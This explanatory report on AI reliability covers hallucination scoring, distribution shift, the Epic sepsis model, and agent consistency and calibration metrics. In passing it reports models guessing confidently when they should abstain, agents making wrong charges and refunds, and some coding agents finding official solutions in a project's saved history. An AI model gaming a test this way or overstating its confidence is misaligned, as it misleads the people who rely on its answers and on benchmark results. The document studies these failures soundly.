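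The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on what the answer is for. Kalai and colleagues point out that misreading an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. They therefore propose "open rubrics", in which each question states the scoring for errors and abstentions. A model can then guess when a mistake would be harmless and abstain otherwise. But chatbot users hardly ever state a penalty, and a model that does well on open rubrics could still be bad at judging for itself how much a mistake would matter.

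### A simple check on four models

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA in February 2026 to see how scoring affects the case for a known remedy. With this remedy, each model answered a question twice, independently, and then judged whether its answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't.

The percentages below are for questions that didn't mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers follow from the scores that Kalai and colleagues report with and without a penalty.

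| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check cut errors by about two thirds for three of the models and by a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But accuracy is a poor basis for that decision because it doesn't measure the harm done by wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro had the worst trade of the four, losing 10 right answers per 100 questions and avoiding 19 wrong ones. Even that trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a bit more than half as much harm as a right answer does good.

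The check can't catch a mistake that the model makes both times, just as voting couldn't help the filing agent that always misfiled handwritten forms. About 37% of the answers that Claude Opus 4.5 still gave after the check were wrong, compared with about 13% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring rule to every question, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score under that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, before any check. Adding the check raised every model's score further at every penalty above zero. At a penalty of 0, the models were instructed never to abstain, and instead picked whichever of their two answers they judged better. This raised accuracy slightly, to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro. Stating the scoring rule would therefore give a developer a reason to adopt the remedy at any penalty.

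The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Those scores mean that fewer than three quarters of the answers they gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than nine tenths at a penalty of 9. The models had clear instructions to answer only above those levels of confidence, so they must have overestimated their chances of being right or answered despite low confidence. Scoring can reward a model for abstaining when its answer is too likely to be wrong, but the model also needs to be able to judge how likely that is.

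The experiment shows that accuracy scores make a useful remedy look bad. It doesn't show how far hallucination would fall if developers changed their tests, because nobody trained a model under the new scoring. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment stylised, and they didn't adjust the models' settings to make the comparison fair.

### How often the newest models are wrong

One widely used test already takes off points for errors. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, reports how models from many developers do on difficult factual questions in subjects such as law, health and software engineering. The test has 3,000 questions, and models must answer without tools such as web search, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts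 to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

The test also has a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did *not* get right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The 22-point difference is the share of questions it answered incorrectly. It didn't get the right answer on 32% of the questions, and it gave a false answer to about 69% of those.

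Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon, also from Google, had a rate of 11% and the highest net score, 54. If Carbon's accuracy is a, its share of wrong answers is 0.11(1 − a), and solving a − 0.11(1 − a) = 0.54 gives an accuracy of about 59%. Argon wasn't among the top three on net score, so it scored at most 46. By the same algebra, its accuracy was at most about 48%.

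The next table also shows how the same answers would score with heavier penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 45 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 48% | 2% | at least 50% | at most 46 | at most 42 | at most 29 |

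Gemini 4 Argon almost never misled anyone, but it left at least half of the questions without a full answer. That trade-off would suit someone checking a drug dose but not someone writing a pub quiz. Claude Fable 5.1 scores best of the three if errors carry no penalty. With a penalty of 9, it scores very badly, and Gemini 4 Argon would beat Gemini 4 Carbon if Argon's accuracy was above about 39%.

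A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model knows much. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis recorded on an earlier version of the test was 1%, by MiniCPM5-1B, a small model. The rate can also rise without a model making more errors. A model that gets 50 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40 has a rate of 20%. If it learned the answers to 35 of the declined questions, it would still make 10 errors, but its rate would be 67%. For someone deciding whether to trust a model, the share of the answers it gives that are wrong is often more useful. For Claude Fable 5.1, that share is about a quarter, or slightly less if some of the remaining replies were partly right.

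Abstaining more doesn't guarantee few errors either. In a separate Google test of factual recall, GPT-5 declined 13% of the questions and answered 55.7% correctly, which was 64.3% of those it attempted, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. It answered the remaining 31% or so incorrectly. Claude 4 Sonnet declined 45% of the same questions.

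Progress has nevertheless been fast. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced its test in November 2025, even the best models scored just above 0, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. A year later the top score was 54, on a version that left out questions that had become too easy. Optimists can fairly cite this as support. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of wrong answers, about 5%, is also hard to reconcile with any strong claim that language models are bound to make things up.

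The incentives have begun to change too. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into a general index of model intelligence. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and avoiding hallucinations (1 minus the hallucination rate) counts for another 5%. With these weights, a model in Gemini 4 Carbon's position would gain from an extra guess only if the guess had a better than 58% chance of being right. But another 10% of the index comes from a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where declining to answer still earns nothing.

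### Looking the answer up

A chatbot can look facts up instead of relying on memory. With retrieval, software searches the web or a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the model's input before the model answers. That input may then include a birthday that was missing from the training data. The singleton bound no longer matters for facts the search can find, because the model only has to read the answer and repeat it correctly.

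Google's FACTS tests measure both kinds of answering, with one set of questions that models answer from memory and another that they answer with a search tool. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the memory questions and 55% fewer on the search questions. Between these two models, answering with search therefore improved faster than answering from memory, but the figures don't show how many errors search itself prevents, because the two sets contain different questions. Gemini 3 Pro led the 15 models tested with an overall score of only 68.8%, which also covers questions about images and supplied documents.

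Search introduces new kinds of failure. Pan and colleagues' maintenance assistant failed because it had retrieved an outdated procedure, and a better memory in the model would not necessarily have helped. A model also has to detect when it needs to search. If it is overconfident, it may answer from a false memory even when a single query would have found the right answer.

Kalai and colleagues note that many people's birthdays are unlisted and that some questions are impossible to answer, so neither search nor larger models will bring accuracy to 100%. If a model searches thoroughly for a birthday and finds nothing, it has good reason to say it doesn't know, but it would still score better by guessing a date on a test that counts only right answers.

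## The view that learned systems fail when conditions differ from their training data

Some researchers think deployed systems fail mainly because the conditions they meet in use differ from their training data. The difference can be as small as a birthday that never appeared in the data, or larger, as when a hospital installs software trained on patient data from other hospitals or a programmer uses a coding agent on a company's private code. Ordinary tests miss the problem because developers usually take the test cases from the same source as the training data.

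Suppose a developer collects photographs, sets 10,000 of them aside at random, trains a classifier on the rest, and finds that it gets 95% of the 10,000 right. Standard statistics then puts its accuracy on further photographs from that source between about 94.6% and 95.4%. The calculation says nothing about photographs from anywhere else. For those, theory offers only a loose guarantee, which Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give as

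|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

Here f is the model, D is the distribution of cases in training and D′ is the distribution in use. The distance d can be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to the same set of cases. If all the test photographs show daylight and a fifth of those in use show dusk, d is 0.2, and the classifier's accuracy in use could be as low as 75%. If every photograph in use comes from a new kind of camera that leaves its own mark on each image, d is 1 and the formula allows any accuracy.

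### Three ways for conditions to differ

Let x be the input to a system and y the right output. The probability of meeting a particular pair can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

A shift in the inputs changes P(x) but not P(y | x). A dog photographed at dusk is still a dog, but dusk photographs may be more common in use than in training. Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of daylight photographs and 70% of dusk ones. If 95% of the test photographs were taken in daylight and the rest at dusk, it scores 96.6%. For a customer who takes half of their photographs at dusk and half in daylight, the same classifier is right 84% of the time.

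A shift in how common each outcome is changes P(y) and leaves P(x | y) alone. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied four US health systems where between 2.2% and 7.1% of patient encounters involved sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Imagine an alarm that goes off for 60% of patients with sepsis and 10% of patients without it. If π is the share of patients who have sepsis, the share of alarms that are correct is

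0.6π / (0.6π + 0.1(1 − π))

When the sepsis alarm goes off, it is correct 31% of the time at a hospital where the sepsis rate is 7.1%, but only 12% of the time where the rate is 2.2%. Nurses at the second hospital would find nearly nine in ten alarms false, even though the alarm is just as likely to go off for a patient with sepsis, and for a patient without it, as at the first.

A shift in the relation between input and output changes P(y | x), so the same input now has a different right answer. The hotel assistant that read 03/04 as 4 March was right for Americans but wrong for the British, who mean 3 April. If the company expands from the United States to Britain and nothing in the request shows where the traveller comes from, 03/04 becomes more likely to mean 3 April.

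The remedy also depends on what has changed. If the inputs have shifted, training on more varied examples helps. If only the outcome rates have changed, engineers can correct the system's scores once they know the new rates. But if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, more data of the old kind only reinforces the old answers, and someone has to supply examples with the new correct answers.

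### Cues that work only in training

Changes in conditions do the most damage when a model has learned to rely on something that merely coincided with the right answer in training. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call this shortcut learning and attribute many of deep learning's problems to it. They note that psychologists have seen similar behaviour in animals, and teachers have seen it in students.

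In a well-known case from dermatology, researchers found that a network for diagnosing skin growths relied heavily on the ink that doctors often draw around growths they suspect are cancerous. Suppose the look of the growth alone would give the right diagnosis 85% of the time, and the ink 92% of the time. Training favours the ink because it reduces the error more. The test photographs also contain ink, so the model that uses it scores seven points higher. But if a clinic used the model on patients whom no doctor had examined yet, there would be no ink, and a model that relied on ink alone would call every growth harmless.

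More photographs from the same doctors wouldn't help. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) point out in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that the doctors may have known things the photographs don't show. If so, the ink carries real information about the diagnosis, and the most accurate model possible on such data has to use it. Improving performance on the test then directly conflicts with improving it in the clinic.

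### Models that tie on the test and part in use

D'Amour and colleagues focused more on a problem that arises without any such conflict. Often many different models fit the training data equally well, but only some of them would work elsewhere. The researchers call the training process underspecified when it can return any of these models and the ordinary test doesn't distinguish between them.

Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model, in which each infected person infects β others a day at first and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate that difference but not β and D separately. The growth rate is 0.2 a day with β = 0.4 and D = 5, and also with β = 0.7 and D = 2. The two versions fit the first weeks identically, but about 15% of the population is infected at the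 peak in the first and about 4.5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

To look for the same thing in neural networks, they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. All 50 scored close to 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, their average accuracy was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's score on the ordinary test did not help predict its score on the pixelated images.

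The researchers repeated the experiment with ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks were trained on images from four types of camera, and their accuracy differed more from network to network on images from a fifth type than on the ordinary test. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on each familiar camera type but markedly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that bought one of these networks could not tell from the ordinary test how well calibrated it would be on a new type of camera.

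Underspecification is in one respect easier to fix than a shortcut that improves accuracy on the data. Some of the models that tie on the ordinary test may work well in the new conditions, and the developer can choose one of those without losing accuracy on that test. But the developer has to test for the conditions that matter, which requires anticipating them.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

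Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model in 2018 that scored patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had built and checked the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83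 that Epic had reported.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%, although it raised an alert in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. About 12% of those alerts were correct. Of the 843 cases the model caught, only 183 involved patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, so in most of the others doctors were already treating the infection when the alert came.

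Much of the drop came from a change in how sepsis was measured, although people often cite this case as an example of a model failing on new patients. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and left out scores from after the intervention. In the notation above, P(y | x) changed because the team had changed the definition of y. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong on its own terms.

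The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Like the ink on the skin, an antibiotic order usually means that a doctor already suspects a problem, in this case an infection. The orders therefore predict sepsis very well once doctors have recognised it, but are useless as an early warning when they haven't. Hospitals wanted that warning, but the developer's test measured how closely the model agreed with doctors.

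*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists tests of the original model at other hospitals, with AUCs ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, addresses the earlier criticisms, and lets each hospital adjust it using data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. The new version beat the old one at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. But with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, so most alerts were still false.

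The right threshold for such a model still depends on the hospital. On a scale of 0 to 100, the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's threshold. The study also does not show how the new version performs before a hospital adjusts it, which is the most important question here. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

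### Better models do better on new data too

Despite these failures, Miller and colleagues found that a good test score is still useful. They trained many models on one set of data, tested each on familiar and on new data, and plotted one accuracy against the other. The testbed covered more than 100,000 evaluations of more than 3,000 models, ranging from modern neural networks to methods that are decades old.

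In most of the comparisons, plotting the models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on familiar data put them almost exactly on a rising line, whatever their design. For 162 satellite-image classifiers trained on pictures from 2002 to 2013, accuracy on familiar data accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy on pictures from 2016 to 2018. Training for longer or on more data of the same kind moved a model up the line. This strongly supports the optimists. When choosing between two models for unfamiliar conditions, it is usually reasonable to pick the one with the higher score on the ordinary test.

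The line lies below the one that would mean equal accuracy on both, however. Miller and colleagues measure accuracy on the probit scale, which turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% about 2). The trend then has the form

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

where Φ⁻¹ is the conversion to that scale. Their lines differ from one data set to another. To see what such a line means for failures, take a = 1 and b = −0.5 as an illustration.

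| Errors on familiar data | Errors on new data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 22% | 2.2 |
| 5% | 13% | 2.5 |
| 1% | 3.4% | 3.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 4.8 |

As models improve, their error rate on new data falls steeply and its gap from the test error rate shrinks in percentage points, but the ratio between the two rates grows. When a model makes errors on 20% of test cases, the test understates its failure rate in new conditions by a factor of less than two. At 0.1%, the factor is almost five, so a customer who expects one failure in 1,000 uses gets about one in 200. Nobody has shown that this trend continues to very high accuracy. If it does, ordinary tests will become more misleading about failure rates just as models become good enough to act alone.

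### When the trend breaks or reverses

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. The most worrying is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, in which models have to detect breast cancer that has spread. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Some models were 95% accurate on images from the hospitals they were trained on. At a new hospital, the accuracy of these models ranged from 95% down to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

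Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) examined the same images more closely in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They retrained the last layer of ten networks already trained on the images, for between one and ten passes through the data. In nearly every case, the versions more accurate at the familiar hospitals were less accurate at the new one. The pattern became obvious when they trained 24 copies at a time with a penalty for relying on the same features, which produced a wider range of models. Across these models, as accuracy at the familiar hospitals increased, accuracy at the new one first rose, then fell.

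Teney and colleagues argue that earlier researchers missed the reversal because they compared finished models of many designs, which tend to behave similarly. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the networks that had made all ten passes, the reversal disappeared from their own results too. They found reversals in four of five further data sets.

Noisy labels can also reverse the usual trend, in which models that are more accurate on familiar data are more accurate on new data too. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports an experiment with handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the right answer. When some training labels were wrong and the models trained long enough to fit them, the models that were more accurate on familiar data were less accurate on new data. The usual trend held when the labels were clean or training stopped early.

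Teney and colleagues attribute the rising line to mild shifts and the falling line to severe ones. That fits the evidence, but it helps a buyer only if someone can tell in advance how severe a shift will be. Published remedies for shortcuts are also hard to choose between. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the methods that did best on one test often did badly on another. They advise choosing the method that does best on the test most similar to the problem at hand.

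### Shift in current language models and agents

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, each trained for one task on one dataset. Chatbots and coding agents learn from much of what people have written, so the same findings may not apply to them.

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used requests that people had sent to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. They trained small language models on requests from one user group, region or period, and tested them on requests from another. A separate AI model compared each answer with one from a model trained on requests from the new setting. The models tested outside their training setting lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the user groups differed. Requests differed far more between regions than between months.

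The 73% does not mean that quality fell by 73%, because a model whose answers were always slightly worse would lose every comparison and might still be useful. The models had only 7 to 14 billion weights and learned from at most a modest sample of requests, so the result applies best to systems such as a customer-service bot that a company has trained on its own past queries.

A cleaner experiment for coding agents uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from popular open-source Python projects. An agent normally has to change a project's code so that its tests pass. The projects are widely available online. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models only a problem's label and a few fragments of its description, with no access to the code. Human experts judged that each model, on more than 65% of the problems, recalled details it had not been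 given.

Chen and colleagues then disguised the projects. Their software renamed files and functions consistently (QuerySet became LedgerSuite, for example), reordered definitions, and rewrote the code near each fault without changing how it worked.

| Model | Solved, original | Solved, disguised | Steps, original | Steps, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11 | 20 |
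| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 20 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46 | 100 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 problems) | 56.7% | 42.3% | 51 | 92 |

The new names caused most of the drop in performance, while rewording the problem description had little effect in this test. On one fault in the web framework Django, an agent took 37 steps in the familiar code and 217 in the disguised version, but made the same repair in both. An agent that can explore the code can make up for part of the shift by doing more work. Of the four models, DeepSeek-v4-Flash explored the most and lost the fewest points.

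Chen and colleagues checked whether the disguise itself made problems harder by applying it to 110 problems newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a drop in the same proportion as before would have meant only four or five fewer problems solved.

*CARE* (2026) reports an encouraging result for a safety layer that limits how often AI-written medical summaries leave things out. Its formal guarantee holds only if new documents resemble those used to set its thresholds. When the researchers moved thresholds from one collection to another, the rate of violations stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 cases and reached 15.5% in the other. The thresholds had enough slack to absorb the shift, but that slack made inefficient use of reviewers' work, and the researchers recommend setting new thresholds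 for each use.

### Does training on nearly everything remove shift?

Wider training clearly helps with shifts in the inputs. A training set with photographs of every kind, for example, includes some taken at dusk. D'Amour and colleagues also tested larger image classifiers that were first trained on a far bigger collection of images. These were 86% accurate on ordinary images and 56% accurate on heavily pixelated ones, compared with 76% and 20% for the smaller models. But the larger models' accuracy still varied with the random seed, about twenty times as much on low-contrast images as on ordinary ones.

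No training set contains everything, though, and the gaps aren't random. Developers can't train on records that hospitals and companies keep private, or on events that haven't happened yet. The answer to a question such as who holds a certain office changes over time, but a system can find the current answer by searching the web if somebody has published it. A hospital's sepsis rate and its staff's habits aren't on the web, and a driverless car will encounter floods and construction zones that nobody filmed.

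Private code is the one area of this kind with good measurements. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) has 731 programming tasks from public projects and 276 from private code, bought from start-ups, that no model is likely to have seen. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the private ones, and GPT-5 solved 23.1% and 14.9%, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, reported that by September 2026 the best model on both sets was Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, with 61.5% and 51.5%. GPT-5.4 had 59.1% and 43.4%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 51.9% and 47.1%.

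Muse Spark 1.1 thus solved nearly three times the share of private tasks that Claude Opus 4.1 had solved in 2025. Learned systems have not stayed helpless on unfamiliar code, but the gap remains. On the probit scale, it was 0.17 and 0.31 for the two 2025 models and between 0.12 and 0.40 for the three 2026 models. This looks like the pattern Miller and colleagues found, in which better models move up the same line.

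The comparison is imperfect because the private tasks may be harder, the 2026 agents ran with different software, and Morph reports that until March 2026 some agents could find the official solution in a project's saved history. Even so, the figures suggest that broad training reduces the failures caused by unfamiliar conditions and leaves the remaining ones concentrated in areas that public tests don't cover.

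### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful measure would be a system's failure rate in unfamiliar conditions divided by its failure rate in familiar ones, on tasks of equal difficulty. For coding agents, researchers could time programmers on tasks from public and private projects that are new to them, pair the tasks that took equally long, and run each new generation of agents on both. If the ratio fell towards 1, broad training would be removing the mismatch between training and deployment. If both failure rates kept falling but the ratio held steady or grew, better models would be helping, but public tests would still understate how often agents fail on private tasks. If the strong form of this view is right, the failure rate on private tasks will stop falling while the rate on public tasks continues to fall.

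In medicine, the test would be to run an unadjusted model at hospitals that contributed nothing to its training, without using its predictions in patient care. Doctors would then review the records to decide who was ill, and only after that could each hospital adjust the model. The results would need to be reported separately for each hospital, because the average over ten hospitals can be good even if the model does no better than chance at one of them.

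## The view that reliability must be measured and built separately from capability

In 2024, ten journalists asked New York City's official chatbot the same question and got different, incorrect answers, according to Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). An accuracy score would show that all ten answers were wrong, but not that they differed. Rabanser and colleagues want developers to measure such problems separately.

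Rabanser and colleagues took their measures from industries in which a failure can kill people. Aviation authorities require flight-critical software to behave identically every time, and sensors to work in extreme temperatures, vibration and turbulence. They also set the strictest limits on the worst failures. The US nuclear regulator models thousands of ways in which a reactor can fail. The researchers found the same four concerns across such industries and turned them into twelve measures for AI agents, each scored from 0 to 1.

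| Dimension | Question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the same task go the same way each time? | Outcome, kinds of action, order of actions, cost |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives a change in conditions? | Faults in tools, changed data formats, rephrased instructions |
| Predictability | Does the agent's confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
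| Safety | How often does the agent break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

Outcome consistency is the (2p − 1)² score introduced earlier, where p is the share of runs that succeed. It reflects the probability that two runs have the same outcome, which is p² + (1 − p)². Doubling that probability and subtracting 1 gives (2p − 1)². An airline agent that approves a valid refund on three of five identical requests and denies it on the other two scores only 0.04.

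Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. This ratio overstates the robustness of very accurate agents. An agent that drops from 99% to 98% scores 0.99, although it now fails twice as often.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The safety score is separate and equals 1 minus the risk, where risk is probability times severity.

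### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing a task, and each run is independent. In eight runs it will almost certainly succeed at least once, since the chance of eight failures is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. The chance that it succeeds all eight times is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k tries pass@k, and the chance of k successes in k tries pass^k. For a single task,

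pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k suits a programmer who can run an agent eight times, test the eight programs and keep one that works, but an airline can't process a refund eight times and keep the best result. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench* for tasks such as refunds. In their test, an agent deals with a simulated customer and passes if it leaves the company's database in the right state and tells the customer what they need to know.

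If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, estimating pass^k as (c/n)^k gives too high a figure on average. Yao and colleagues instead calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, which is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. For 18 successes in 20 runs and k = 8, their method gives 35%, while (c/n)^k gives 43%.

OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight attempts, was only about 25%. If all the tasks were equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61⁸), so GPT-4o must have been able to complete some tasks nearly every time.

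### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model normally picks each word partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved, and at zero the model always picks the word to which it assigns the highest probability. Even at that setting, identical requests often get different answers in practice.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, whereas doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server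 is. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable words the model chooses, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

Thinking Machines asked one model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. But in a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds without the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version of it.

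This fix made the model more consistent without making it more capable. But it guarantees the same answer only when the input text is identical. Two customers who word a question differently could still get contradictory answers, which is why Rabanser and colleagues test rephrasing separately.

### Good confidence on average and good warnings

An agent's confidence can be right on average and still be useless as a warning. Suppose a coding agent reviews 100 proposed changes, gets 70 right, and reports 70% confidence in every one. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help find the 30 mistakes. It lacks discrimination, which is measured as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. This is the same measure as the AUC of the sepsis alarm, and 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

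The Brier score combines both qualities. If c_i is the agent's confidence on task i, and y_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then for T tasks

Brier score = 1 − (1/T) Σ (c_i − y_i)²

Statisticians usually leave out the "1 −", so that lower is better. The agent that always says 70% scores 1 − (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) = 0.79. A second agent is also right 70 times out of 100, but says 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. It scores 0.97, even though it is less well calibrated, with an average confidence of 75.5% against an accuracy of 70%. A team could accept the second agent's confident reviews and check the other 30 by hand.

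### Testing 15 models

The idea that a more capable model may be less reliable predates Rabanser and colleagues' work. They cite *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), in which Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that newer models in several families often gave plausible wrong answers where older ones had avoided the question. The newer models also still made mistakes on easy questions, so users couldn't identify a range of questions where they could safely trust the answers. Rewording a question affected the newer models less, but still changed some answers. Later models such as gpt-5-thinking-mini abstain much more, so the rise in false answers wasn't an unavoidable result of making models larger.

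Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires a general assistant to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after dropping 24 others that contained errors.

- Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.
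- GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- Software disrupted a fifth of the agent's calls to its tools, for example with timeouts or server errors.
- In another set of runs, the researchers changed formats without changing the meaning, so that 14:00 became 2:00 PM.
- After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.
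- GPT-4o read the records of each run, looking for broken rules and judging how serious they were.

### What improved and what did not

Calibration and safety improved noticeably in recent models. Their stated confidence is closer to how often they succeed, especially for Anthropic's models, although most models remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. Recent models also break fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violation.

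Agents' ability to tell which tasks they had failed, called discrimination, improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Agents did become better at estimating how often they succeed, but that would be little help to an office that wanted to send doubtful cases to a clerk.

Consistency improved little. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Their use of computing power also varied a lot, particularly on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate but no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

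Most agents coped almost perfectly with faults and changed formats, and 12 of the 15 scored at least 0.95 for faults. But the fault test was mild. According to the published pseudocode, the software retried each disrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Since 20% of calls were disrupted, only about 2% of all calls failed permanently (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

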